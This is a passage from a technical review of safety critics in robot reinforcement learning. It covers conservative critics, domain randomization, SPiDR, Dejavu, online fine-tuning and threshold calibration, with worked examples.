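Too much conservatism can stop a robot from doing anything. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if the weight is much too large, no action passes the filter and the program would draw new ones forever, so they limit it to 100 candidates.

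Milder caution slows learning. *COP-Q* (2026) compares ways of combining two critics on simulated walking robots. Robots trained with the standard conservative methods learned slowly, which the paper attributes to overly pessimistic estimates. Those trained with the paper's own less pessimistic method fell about as often or less, and a humanoid fell substantially less. Caution in training therefore doesn't always lead to a safer robot, perhaps because a robot that learns slowly also takes longer to learn to balance.

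A robot can also have a low failure count because it isn't doing its task. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several of the methods compared kept costs low by staying in "safe but unproductive regions" and never finishing the task. These methods would look good in a study that reported only violations.

False alarms can also reinforce themselves. The filter keeps blocked actions out of the data, so $\beta$ for a blocked action shrinks while the policy may keep proposing it. The ratio $\pi/\beta$ then grows, and the conservative term raises the score further. The penalty on risk should eventually stop the policy from proposing the action, but the robot will never collect data showing that it was safe.

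Srinivasan and colleagues designed SQRL's data collection to avoid a critic that is "too pessimistic". In their simulated tests, SQRL dropped the cube less often than either *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* or a method that gets cautious estimates from an ensemble. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, since SQRL also has a filter and a separate critic for failure, but it does show that a method can be safer without more pessimistic estimates.

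One response is to train a cautious final policy but let the robot explore less cautiously. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* chooses exploratory actions using the low end of its critics' cost estimates. This is reasonable in a simulator, where failures do no damage, but dangerous on a robot whose critics already understate the risk.

### Evidence from real robots

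The closest hardware result comes from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which tests the SOOPER algorithm on a real race car. In one experiment, a simulation-trained policy drove the car for about ten minutes and collected 25,000 transitions. The researchers used these data to train a starting policy, penalizing reward and cost wherever a learned dynamics model was uncertain. Across five random seeds, SOOPER then improved the car's driving while staying within its cost limit during learning.

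This result is encouraging for pessimism in general, but the penalty came from an estimate of uncertainty about the real car's behaviour. That estimate was based on real driving, so a critic trained only in simulation doesn't have it.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) tests simulation-trained policies with different levels of caution, in simulation and on a real quadruped. A cautious policy may cope well with rocks but be too slow on flat ground, so the system adapts its level of caution to the terrain. As in the 2023 quadruped work, the critics estimate task reward, so the results measure how robustly the robot walks, not how accurately it predicts a fall.

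The da Vinci critic in Recovery RL was a pessimistic *safety* critic that missed every violation that occurred, but it had trained on real data.

None of these hardware tests compares a conservative simulation-trained safety critic with an ordinary one. The comparison would need little robot time, because both critics could score the same recorded actions. An engineer would then check whether the conservative critic raises scores more before failures than elsewhere. If it raises them equally everywhere, lowering the ordinary critic's threshold would have the same effect.

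## Training critics across many simulated dynamics

A critic can raise its scores more where the simulator is wrong only if its training contains some clue about where that is. Domain randomization can provide this clue. It trains the critic across many copies of the simulator with different friction, masses or motor strengths, and the copies' predictions differ most where the outcome depends on the physics. However, standard domain randomization averages over the copies, which can hide danger that appears in only some of them.

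### How averaging dilutes risk

Ordinary domain randomization puts the transitions from every simulated copy into the same training data. The critic's inputs include the robot's state and action but not the friction or mass, so minimizing the squared loss moves the critic's score towards the average of the targets from all the copies.

The earlier example, with a constant chance of falling, a risk discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, can be extended to two simulators. One has a carpet, where the robot falls in 5% of steps, and the other has a polished floor, where it falls in 15%. The correct scores are 0.167 for the carpet and 0.375 for the polished floor. If the carpet supplies 90% of the training steps, 6% of all steps end in a fall, and the critic learns a score of 0.194 for both floors. This is far below the threshold, so the recovery policy never takes over on the polished floor.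 The polished floor would have to supply 57% of the steps to raise the score to 0.3.

Dilution gets worse if each floor gets a fixed share of the episodes rather than the steps, because falls end episodes early. An episode lasts 20 steps on average on the carpet and fewer than seven on the polished floor. When a tenth of the episodes are on the polished floor, they make up only 3.6% of the steps, and the score drops to 0.176.

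The critic in this example is well calibrated over the mixture of floors, but that doesn't help a robot that spends all day on one polished floor.

Widening the range of simulated physics may not help either. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) varied a simulated race car's throttle parameter, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9, but the trained policy still broke its cost limit in the test simulator. A wider range adds sluggish cars as well as fast ones, so the average does not necessarily become more cautious.

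Besides averaging, an error shared by all the simulators can also lead a policy to break the safety limit. As and colleagues construct a case in which every simulator is slightly too optimistic in the same way. In one example, an action leads to a costly state 55% of the time in simulation and 60% of the time in reality, and the limit is 55%. The policy chooses this action because it earns the most reward, and so breaks the limit in reality. Planning for the worst simulator would lead to the same choice, because all the simulators are identical.

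### How SPiDR turns disagreement into cost

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", starts from a bound on a policy's real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}} \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[C_{\xi}] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D_{\xi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the policy's expected discounted cost and $\xi$ is one setting of the simulator's physics. $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states that this simulator and the real robot would produce, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so unlike total variation, it is small for a one-millimetre error. $L$ limits how much the future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

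Nobody can compute $D_\xi$ without data from the robot. SPiDR replaces it with the spread of the simulators' own predictions:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \text{Var}\left(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\right)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. Training then goes like this:

1. The algorithm samples a batch of simulators to run in parallel, and a further group of $n$ simulators for each of them.
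2. The policy picks an action, and its own simulator produces the next state and the ordinary cost $c$.
3. The other $n$ simulators each predict a next state from the same state and action, and the algorithm computes $v$.
4. The algorithm stores $c + \lambda v$ as the cost of the step, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution.
5. A standard constrained learning algorithm trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the total stored cost under the limit.

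In the version that As and colleagues use most, a critic learns to estimate the discounted sum of these stored costs. If its average estimate is above the limit, the next policy update reduces cost. Otherwise, the update increases reward. The critic shapes the policy only during training and doesn't filter actions on the robot.

The penalty varies from state to state, unlike a lower threshold. In a simulated pole-balancing task, $v$ was highest for strong actions taken when the pole was nearly upright, where small differences in physics soon lead to different outcomes. But $v$ is only a rough guide to danger, because the simulators may differ on something harmless, such as how far a robot coasts across an empty room. It also adds the variances of positions and velocities, so its size depends on the units.

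### When the real robot is outside the range

The safety guarantee from As and colleagues has two parts. The first is a proof that a policy within its limit is safe on the robot if the penalty covers the true distance to the worst simulator. The proof assumes that some policy can meet the penalised limit and that future cost changes smoothly with the state. The second assumption is hard to meet for a walking robot, because a difference of one millimetre can determine whether a foot clears a step.

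They then bound the true distance using the spread. With high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_\xi(s,a) \le k_1\,v(s,a) + k_2\,\varepsilon + r_n$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants, and $r_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of simulators $n$ grows. Adding simulators does not change $k_2\,\varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real dynamics from the mixture of all the simulators. This divergence is infinite if the robot can reach a next state that has zero probability under the mixture. The proof also assumes that the predicted next states always differ by some minimum amount, which As and colleagues consider realistic because physical systems are noisy.

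Suppose the simulated friction ranges from 0.6 to 1.0, and the feet grip at walking pace in every simulator. The predictions barely differ, so $v$ is close to zero. On a real floor with friction of 0.3, the feet slide. Increasing $\lambda$ does little because it multiplies a number near zero. The penalty is therefore weakest against an error that all the simulators share.

The experimental results are more encouraging than this example. In each of six simulated tasks, As and colleagues changed something at test time that they had held fixed or left out in training.

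| Task | Varied in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Motor gain | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Motor gain | Torso length |
| Running quadruped | Some motor gains | Friction, torso density, another motor gain |
| Walking humanoid | Hip motor gains | Friction, knee motor gain |
| Navigation among hazards | Motor gains | Damping, mass |
| Race car | Settings of a simple car model | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

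SPiDR kept the cost within its limit on all six tasks, over five random seeds. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization or in a single simulator broke the limit on all six. RAMU, a method that gives more weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future cost, did about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks but broke the limit on the race car.

SPiDR probably coped with unfamiliar friction because different kinds of mismatch affect the same movements. Motor gain and friction both matter most in fast, unstable movements, so a policy that avoids those movements because the motor gain is uncertain is also less likely to slip.

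As and colleagues measured the gap in each policy's total cost between the training and test simulators. Ordinary domain randomization understated the test cost. SPiDR's average penalty was larger than the gap on all six tasks, though only just for the humanoid. The paper shows whether policies stayed within their limits, but it doesn't measure the critic's calibration, because it never compares the critic's predictions with the costs that followed.

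### A race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues also tested simulation-trained policies, running five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1. The car's cost was its kinetic energy while it overlapped an obstacle, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. The Go1's cost was 1 for each step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range.

On both robots, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the cost limit in simulation but went well above it on hardware, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it in both settings. The Go1 result held when As and colleagues repeated the test with a different learning algorithm. This is direct evidence that a policy's cost can be higher on hardware than in simulation, even when the simulated physics are varied. The paper gives the hardware costs only as plots of totals for whole policies,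 so they can't show in which states the critic underestimated cost. The Go1 result also concerns joint angles, which the robot measures accurately, and a critic that predicts them well could still predict falls poorly.

The extra caution reduced task performance only slightly. On the Go1, reward dropped by about the same amount from simulation to hardware with either method. The race car did better with SPiDR, because the ordinary policies drove too fast and often overshot the target. RAMU followed its commands in about 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. But RAMU was trained without domain randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed.

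They also tried the simplest alternative on the race car, training with a stricter cost limit. Even with a limit of zero in simulation, the real car exceeded its allowed cost, partly because the learning algorithm never found a policy that met the zero limit.

SPiDR had one advantage over these baselines, which was that As and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on the real robot. They started with a large value and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the starting value is large enough, and that the later trials only recover performance. But simulation alone can't show how large the starting value must be, so choosing it requires knowing roughly how good the simulator is.

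### Average, penalised and worst-case critics

A worst-case critic takes the highest risk over the simulators at every step:

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\max_\xi \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

This prevents dilution, since a dangerous simulator counts fully however rare it is. But the maximum applies separately at each step, so the score can assume a slippery floor while the robot brakes and a grippy one when its foot could catch. No single floor behaves like that, and the score can end up higher than the risk in any of the simulators. (A reach-avoid critic like the one Hsu and colleagues use looks for the worst moment along a path, which is a different kind of worst case. It can still average over the physics.)

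The two floors show what each critic would learn. For the penalised critic, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the next state is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 if it hasn't.

| What the critic estimates | Score on carpet (correct: 0.167) | Score on polished floor (correct: 0.375) |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Average risk plus a penalty for spread | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Highest risk in any simulator | 0.375 | 0.375 |
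| Risk on the current floor | 0.167 | 0.375 |

With the threshold at 0.3, the average critic misses the danger on the polished floor, while the penalised and worst-case critics raise false alarms on the carpet. If $\lambda$ were 0.4, the penalised score would be 0.285, and that critic would miss the danger too. If the real floor made the robot fall in 25% of steps, the correct score would be 0.5, and every score in the table would be too low.

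Worst-case training is also harder to carry out. It usually means solving a nested problem, as noted by As and colleagues, with the policy minimising cost while the physics maximises it, and the worst physics for cost may differ from the worst for reward. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises these methods for producing overly conservative policies. Some protection against changed physics is still necessary. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that earlier guarantees for moving a safe agent to a new environment assumed that the safety-related dynamics stay the same. Its method makes the agent robust in a controlled environment before the move.

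### What recent history adds

The last row of the table requires a critic that can identify which floor the robot is on. The current state rarely contains this information, but the last second of movement might. If the same motor command moves the body less than usual, the robot may be carrying a load. If the feet keep sliding, the floor is probably slippery.

Let $h$ be the recent states and actions, and let $Q_\xi$ be the correct score under physics $\xi$. For a fixed policy that looks only at the current state, and physics that stay the same throughout the episode, the correct score given the history is

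$$Q(h,s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi\mid h)}\left[Q_\xi(s,a)\right]$$

This is still an average, but the weights now depend on what has just happened to the robot. Suppose that in each step the robot has a 5% chance of slipping and recovering on the carpet and a 50% chance on the polished floor. Before it moves, there is a 10% chance that the floor is polished, and the score is about 0.19. After one slip, that chance is 53% and the score is 0.28. After a second consecutive slip, the chance is 92% and the score is 0.36, so the recovery policy takes over. A critic that sees only the current state can't take the first slip into account when the second one happens.

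A history-based critic can still fail if the robot falls the first time it slips. A very cautious robot may never slip, so its history won't show that the floor is polished. And if the real friction is outside the simulated range, the critic has to extrapolate to histories that were not in its training data.

As and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy under domain randomization may need history, but they use only the current state for simplicity. The friction-and-payload estimator that Zhong and colleagues added for a quadruped is one way to supply the missing information. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* uses a learned summary of the environment and adjusts, during deployment, how cautious the policy is. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) proves that an agent stays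 safe while it adapts to a new environment, but its experiments are in gridworlds, and it leaves shifts away from the training distribution to future work.

### Testing a policy before the robot uses it

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) makes no assumption about how close the simulators are to reality. It starts with a policy that already runs safely in the real environment and a candidate replacement trained in simulation. Its method, Dejavu, uses recordings of the existing policy to estimate the candidate's cost in the real environment before the candidate runs there.

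Dejavu estimates a candidate policy's average cost by reweighting data collected under the old policy. If the candidate would turn sharply 40% of the time in a situation where the old policy did so 20% of the time, the costs that followed a sharp turn count double. Dejavu then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost and deploys the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. The bound stays valid however often engineers check it, so they can stop collecting data as soon as the candidate passes.

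With the settings used in the experiments, the main theorem guarantees at most a 10% chance that any deployed policy ever exceeds the cost limit, no matter how many times the policy is replaced or how bad the simulator is. A bad simulator only makes candidates harder to approve. The theorem assumes that the first policy is safe, the recordings are independent, the real dynamics stay fixed, and no candidate's training uses the recordings that will test it.

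It also assumes a cap on the weights, which multiply from step to step, so ten doublings in a row give a weight of 1,024. If a weight exceeds the cap, Dejavu cuts it down, and the estimated cost can then be too low. Candidates therefore have to stay fairly close to the old policy.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated benchmarks, with 20 random seeds each, but not on a physical robot. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three benchmarks. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward, and its penalty had to be tuned for each environment. The amount of data required may be the main obstacle to using Dejavu on hardware. On two of the benchmarks, it could use up to 10 million steps from the simulated environment that stood in for the real one. A robot running at 50 steps per second would need about 56 hours to collect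 that many.

Dejavu tests a policy's average cost, so failures can still be diluted, though in a different way. A candidate that falls on polished floors can pass if the robot rarely meets them while the old policy is running.

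## How robot data correct a critic

Some of the simulator's errors show up only on the robot, however widely an engineer varies the simulator. Engineers can use data from the robot to correct for these errors, either by training the critic further or by changing the threshold. Both corrections depend on which actions the robot has tried, and the critic limits that range by blocking some actions.

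### One step of online training

Recovery RL updates its critic after every step the robot takes. The recovery buffer starts with all the pretraining transitions, and each step adds the action the robot executed and the violation signal. The algorithm then draws 1,000 transitions from this buffer and adjusts the critic once. The proposed action goes only to the task policy's buffer.

The critic has to train on the executed action because that action caused what happened next. Training on the proposed action would pair a dangerous proposal with the recovery policy's safe outcome and lower the proposal's risk score.

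A collision takes a while to change the scores of the steps before it because the training targets come from a slowly updated copy of the network. In the da Vinci experiment, Thananjeyan and colleagues moved this copy 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update, so it needs about 138 updates to cover half the distance. A new risk estimate must pass through the copy once for each step it moves back from the collision. If the critic could not already predict a certain kind of collision, it could therefore need several hundred robot steps to learn to predict one five steps ahead.

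SQRL's published fine-tuning algorithm does not update the critic. It does adjust the weight of its safety penalty, but that weight depends on the critic's scores and not on actual failures, so no number of falls on the robot would make the system more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether the critic is updated, because they also describe a safety layer that adapts alongside the policy and compare versions with and without online training of the critic.

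### Why false alarms outlast missed warnings

If the critic underrates an action's risk, the robot executes the action, and the outcome eventually reveals the error, sometimes without a fall. Suppose a foot slides on a polished floor and the robot catches itself. If the critic already gives the tilted posture a high risk score, that score becomes part of the training target for the step that caused the slide, and the step's score rises. But if feet never slid in simulation, the critic may score the posture as safe, and then only a fall will correct it.

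If the critic overestimates an action's risk, the robot never executes that action, so no outcome contradicts the score. The score may still fall indirectly, because a neural network tends to change its scores for similar actions together. The error is easier to correct when the critic overestimates the risk of every action in a state. In Recovery RL, the recovery policy still acts in that state, and its safe outcomes go into the recovery buffer.

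Chance adds to the imbalance. Suppose the robot avoids actions scored above 0.3, and the critic's score for an action is the share of falls in its first ten attempts. An action that causes a fall in 20% of attempts has a 12% chance of causing four or more falls in those ten. The robot then stops taking the action, so the score is never corrected. An action that causes a fall in 40% of attempts has a 38% chance of causing three or fewer, but the robot then keeps taking it, and later falls raise the score. Once the robot has failed often enough to correct the scores that were too low, online training therefore tends to leave the critic too cautious.

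Those failures can take a long time to collect. If the robot fails in 2% of episodes, three failures take 150 episodes on average, and 150 episodes have a 42% chance of containing fewer than three. The robot must run 149 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one failure, and 313 for a 95% chance of at least three. At two minutes per episode, including the reset, 313 episodes take more than ten hours. The three failures might be a slip, a stumble over a cable and a late turn, which have little in common. If the critic improves enough to halve the failure rate, the next three failures will take twice as long on average.

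### What to train on

**Mixing simulated and real data.** If the buffer holds a million simulated transitions and the robot adds 1,000, a random batch of 1,000 will contain about one transition from the robot. The da Vinci critic didn't have this problem because its buffer started with only 6,000 transitions, so 1,000 new ones would make up about a seventh of each batch.

An engineer can instead fix the share of each batch that comes from the real robot. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the trade-off between retaining old knowledge and adapting to new data. The example with a constant chance of failure shows how a fixed share affects the score. In it, the simulated robot falls in 5% of steps and the real one in 15%, the risk discount is 0.8, and the threshold is 0.3.

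| Robot's share of each batch | Score the critic learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 |
| 25% | 0.231 |
| 50% | 0.286 |
| 75% | 0.333 |
| 100% | 0.375 |

The score stays below the threshold even when half of each batch comes from the robot. The critic learns a compromise between the two sources, as it does between floors under domain randomization.

If a simulation-trained critic is then trained on robot data alone, it may forget failures that it learned about in simulation. Suppose the simulator included falls down a staircase, and the robot then spends a week on a flat floor. None of the new data involve stairs, but every update changes network weights that also affect the critic's risk scores for stairs. Since nearly all the new outcomes are safe, those scores will probably drift down.

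A small buffer of recent data has the same weakness. Srinivasan and colleagues use one to train SQRL's critic during pretraining, because it seemed to give better estimates of the failure probability. That works while failures are common. If a robot fails in 2% of episodes, a buffer of its last ten episodes has an 82% chance of containing no failures. It is probably safest to keep simulated failures for situations the robot hasn't encountered, and to phase out simulated data where the robot has plenty of its own.

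**Oversampling failures.** Failures are rare, and sampling them more often than they occur inflates the critic's scores unless the loss is reweighted. Suppose the simulated robot from the table, which falls in 5% of steps, trains on batches in which each fall appears three times as often as it should. Falls then make up 13.6% of the transitions, and the critic learns a score of 0.353 instead of the correct 0.167. That is above the threshold, so the robot would stop unnecessarily. Giving each oversampled fall a third of the normal weight in the loss corrects the average target, and every batch still contains some falls.

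This inflation occurs only when the sampling depends on how an action turned out. Collecting data in dangerous places, as with the deliberate collisions on the da Vinci robot, or trying dangerous actions more often than usual does not cause it, because the critic scores a particular action in a particular state.

In a lookup table, the learning rate is the fraction of the difference between the score and its target that each update removes. In an example with the same robot, the critic's score starts at 0.167, the correct score is 0.375, and the critic learns once from each new step. At a learning rate of 10%, the average score passes the threshold after 32 steps, or about five falls. At 1%, it takes 319 steps and about 48 falls.

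If learning continues at the faster rate, the score keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.02 at the slower rate, so it would drop below the threshold fairly often. A replay buffer reduces the number of falls required, because the critic learns from each one many times, but a few unrepresentative falls can then influence it heavily.

**Near-misses.** Counting near-misses, such as any tilt beyond 20 degrees, as violations provides more labels. If near-misses are ten times as common as falls, collecting three takes 15 episodes on average, instead of the 150 needed for three falls. But the critic then estimates the chance of a near-miss, so the old threshold no longer corresponds to the same risk of falling. The ratio of near-misses to falls can also change from place to place. On carpet, the robot may recover from nearly every tilt, while on a polished floor,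 half of its tilts may end in falls.

An intervention by a human supervisor is an even less certain label. If every intervention counts as a failure, the critic learns to predict when the supervisor gets nervous, and it will overestimate the risk of actions that only look alarming. If interventions count as safe, the critic learns that the actions before them were harmless. A third option is to end the recording at the intervention and use the critic's own score for the last state as the target. This adds no false evidence either way, but it also can't correct a critic that underestimated the risk in that state.

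### When a conservative critic meets real outcomes

A critic that starts with deliberately distorted scores can change abruptly when online training begins. The best evidence comes from reward critics, where a conservative estimate is too *low*. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained policies on fixed datasets with conservative Q-learning, then fine-tuned them in simulation. In a task where the policy picked up objects using camera images, the average Q-value jumped as soon as fine-tuning started, and the success rate dropped. Success recovered while the Q-values moved to the right scale.

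Suppose the policy's usual action earns a reward of 0.5, but the critic estimates it at 0.1. The robot tries a worse action that earns 0.3, and the new data raise its estimate to 0.3. The worse action now has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to it and loses what it learned from the dataset.

Cal-QL prevents this with a floor under the estimates. It replaces the conservative term in the critic's loss with

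$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\right)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, in practice the one that collected the dataset. Its value comes from the rewards that followed in the recordings. Once an estimate is below this value, the term stops pushing it down.

Over 11 simulated tasks, fine-tuning with Cal-QL raised the average score from 44 to 90 out of 100, while ordinary conservative Q-learning went from 42 to 71. When the conservative term was switched off at the start of fine-tuning, the score fell from 42 to 29. The floor helped most when the dataset was narrow. In a test with a varied dataset, the ordinary method's estimates were already on a reasonable scale, and the floor made little difference.

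**With the sign reversed.** A conservative safety critic starts with scores that are too high, and safe outcomes on the robot pull them down. The abrupt change of scale should therefore carry over. The remedy has a mirror image too, which is a ceiling in place of the floor:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\min\left(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}_{\text{risk}}(s)\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

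This term stops raising a score once it reaches the risk of a reference policy that is more dangerous than the current one.

However, conservative reward critics and conservative safety critics affect behaviour differently. When a robot tries an action, the action's estimated reward rises from a low starting point, which attracts the policy to new actions and can make it abandon what it has learned. When the robot tries an action safely, the action's risk score falls. Familiar actions then look even safer than untried ones, so the policy tends to keep to them. Safety critics also carry a danger that reward critics do not, because many safe steps could lower the scores of similar but dangerous actions. The safety margin may then disappear before the robot has met the failures that the margin was supposed to prevent.

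A ceiling from a simulator can also be too low. Suppose a reckless reference policy has a risk of 0.25 in simulation, while the current policy's correct score on the real robot is 0.375. The conservative term would then stop raising the score at 0.25, well below the real risk. Nakamoto and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't consider fine-tuning on a different task from the pretraining one, and a change of physics raises the same difficulty.

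*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies this handover for policies with a limit on total cost. Its offline method raises the estimated cost of actions missing from the dataset. Most of the recorded actions had no cost, so the critic estimated a cost near zero for familiar actions and a high cost for unfamiliar ones. In BallCircle, a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, the pretrained policy earned a reward of 166. After 300 episodes of ordinary fine-tuning, its reward had fallen to 55 and its cost was zero. The researchers call this reluctance to explore "inertia".

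Ordinary fine-tuning didn't always produce cautious behaviour. With a simulated running robot and the same cost limit, the cost reached 181. A critic that is conservative at the start of fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour later.

Their method, Marvel, corrects both the reward and cost critics before fine-tuning begins. It keeps the policy fixed and retrains the critics on the same dataset without the conservative penalty. Chen and colleagues then compared the critics' rankings with outcomes in the simulated environment. For state-action pairs from the dataset, the cost critic's rank correlation with the true cost rose from 0.17 to 0.83 in BallCircle and from −0.43 to 0.49 in another task, CarRun. For randomly chosen pairs, it rose only to 0.36 and 0.13, so the critic still ranked unfamiliar actions poorly.

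After 300 episodes in BallCircle, Marvel had a reward of 580 at a cost of 19. In a comparison without one of Marvel's exploration terms, correcting only the cost critic gave a final reward of 64, while correcting both critics gave 511. Starting the correction from new, untrained critics gave a reward of about 1 and a cost of 51, which suggests that even critics with poor rankings contain useful information.

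Marvel's retraining step works because the dataset comes from the environment in which the policy will later run. Retraining a simulation-trained safety critic on simulated data would move its scores towards the correct ones *for the simulator*, so correcting the dynamics gap requires recordings from the robot. Marvel can also cause a spike in safety cost at the start of fine-tuning, before its controller increases the penalty on cost. This is harmless in simulation, but on a robot it could mean a series of crashes.

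Other methods ease the switch to online training by adding new data early. *FORCE* (2026) collects a small batch of attempts with the current policy and adds them to the old data before full online training. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a second critic on the old data and a few new transitions, then gradually changes each critic's weight. Its own method does not carry over a pretrained critic, and in a toy problem this gave more accurate values during fine-tuning. A robot that relies on its critic for protection can't easily do the same, because it would have no warnings at the start. It would be safer to keep the old critic as the filter while a new one learns from the robot's data.

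### Corrections that leave the network alone

Retraining a network takes a lot of robot data and can have side effects in states the robot never visits. An engineer can instead leave the network as it is and change only how the robot uses the network's scores.

The quickest correction is to lower the threshold. This needs almost no data, and the engineer can do it before the robot's first step. But as the example of carpet and polished floor showed, it works only if the critic underestimates risk by about the same amount in all cases near the threshold.

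A monotone rescaling replaces each score $q$ with $g(q)$, where $g$ is an increasing function that the engineer fits to logged scores and outcomes. A common choice has two parameters:

$$g(q)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-a\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-b\right)},\qquad a>0$$

Here $b$ shifts all the scores up or down, and $a$ stretches or compresses them. The fit assumes that a given score always corresponds to the same real risk, which may stop being true when the floor or the policy changes. It also needs enough failures to estimate both $a$ and $b$.

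Rescaled scores are easier to interpret, but if a robot only compares them with a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$, rescaling is equivalent to moving the threshold. Because $g$ is increasing, $g(q)>\varepsilon$ exactly when $q>g^{-1}(\varepsilon)$. For instance, if all the scores are 0.4 times what they should be, multiplying them by 2.5 and keeping a threshold of 0.3 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.12.

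The correction is possible when the critic understates risk, because the robot executed the actions that scored between 0.12 and 0.3 and its log contains their outcomes. If the critic overstates risk, the threshold should go up. But the robot blocked the actions that scored just above the old threshold, so it has no outcomes for them, and raising the threshold would require extrapolating the fitted curve.

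A conformal threshold comes with a guarantee about missed warnings. The engineer sets aside $n$ robot episodes that ended in failure and played no part in training. For each one, the engineer finds the highest risk score up to the last moment at which recovery could still have worked, then sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. To miss at most a fraction $\alpha$ of failures, the threshold goes just below the peak in position

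$$k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and nine failed episodes, $k$ is 1, so the threshold goes just below the lowest of the nine peaks. If a tenth episode fails under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The critic can miss that failure only if the new peak is the lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

That guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine failed episodes the engineer might have collected. For any particular set, the chance that the real miss rate is above 10% can be 39%, since $0.9^9=0.387$. If 2% of episodes fail, collecting even nine failures takes 450 episodes on average.

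The guarantee also assumes that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that old and new ones could be shuffled without changing their statistics. Simulator recordings don't meet this condition, so the episodes have to come from the robot. A new floor, a worn motor or a task policy that keeps learning would also violate it. Even if the episodes are exchangeable, the guarantee covers only whether an alarm occurs in time, and the recovery policy may still fail.

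None of these corrections can fix a wrong ranking. In the earlier example of two actions, the critic scored the dangerous one below the safer one, and applying any increasing function to the scores keeps that order. A conformal threshold could meet its guarantee by blocking both actions, but the robot would then be unable to do its task.

In CarRun, the cost critic that Chen and colleagues started with had a correlation of −0.43, which means that higher-cost actions tended to get lower scores. A threshold on those scores would therefore tend to block lower-cost actions first. Fixing a ranking like this requires retraining on data from the right environment. If two floors look the same in the critic's inputs, it also needs an input that tells them apart, such as the robot's recent movements.

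## Results of updating safety critics during robot learning

Some experiments in this section update a critic inside a simulator, and others start with data recorded on a physical robot. None updates a simulation-trained critic on a physical robot, which would be the most direct test of whether robot data can correct such a critic. The experiments differ mainly in what changes between pretraining and use, which can be the task policy, the physics or the robot's surroundings.

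### Switching off online updates in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the effect of online updates in simulated block extraction, where a gripper has to lift a red block without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more. They collected pretraining data by using a simple controller to steer the gripper towards the red block, and random noise near the blocks caused accidents. The data contained 20,000 transitions, 363 of them with violations.

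Recovery RL also reports experiments that removed one part of the method at a time. Performance was far worse without pretraining, but dropped much less without online updates to the critic and recovery policy. Performance stayed good with as few as 1,000 pretraining transitions and fell sharply below that. If that smaller dataset had the same proportion of violations as the full one, it contained about 18 violations.

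A well-pretrained critic seems to have needed little updating in this test, but its pretraining data came from the same simulated environment, so the physics never changed. The updates only had to correct ordinary learning errors and adjust to the switch from the data-collection controller to the learned policies. On a robot with less grip than the simulated one, a frozen critic would also keep the error caused by the difference in dynamics, and updates could matter much more. The result also does not show that 1,000 transitions can correct a critic that has learned the wrong physics.

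The da Vinci experiment doesn't show whether updating the critic helps, because Recovery RL's critic kept learning in all three runs, with no frozen version for comparison. The experiment instead compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and with Lagrangian relaxation, which uses the same kind of pretrained critic to penalise risk in the policy's objective. Recovery RL was generally safer and more successful than either, which is evidence for using a recovery policy instead of a penalty.

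### Adapting a critic to changed physics

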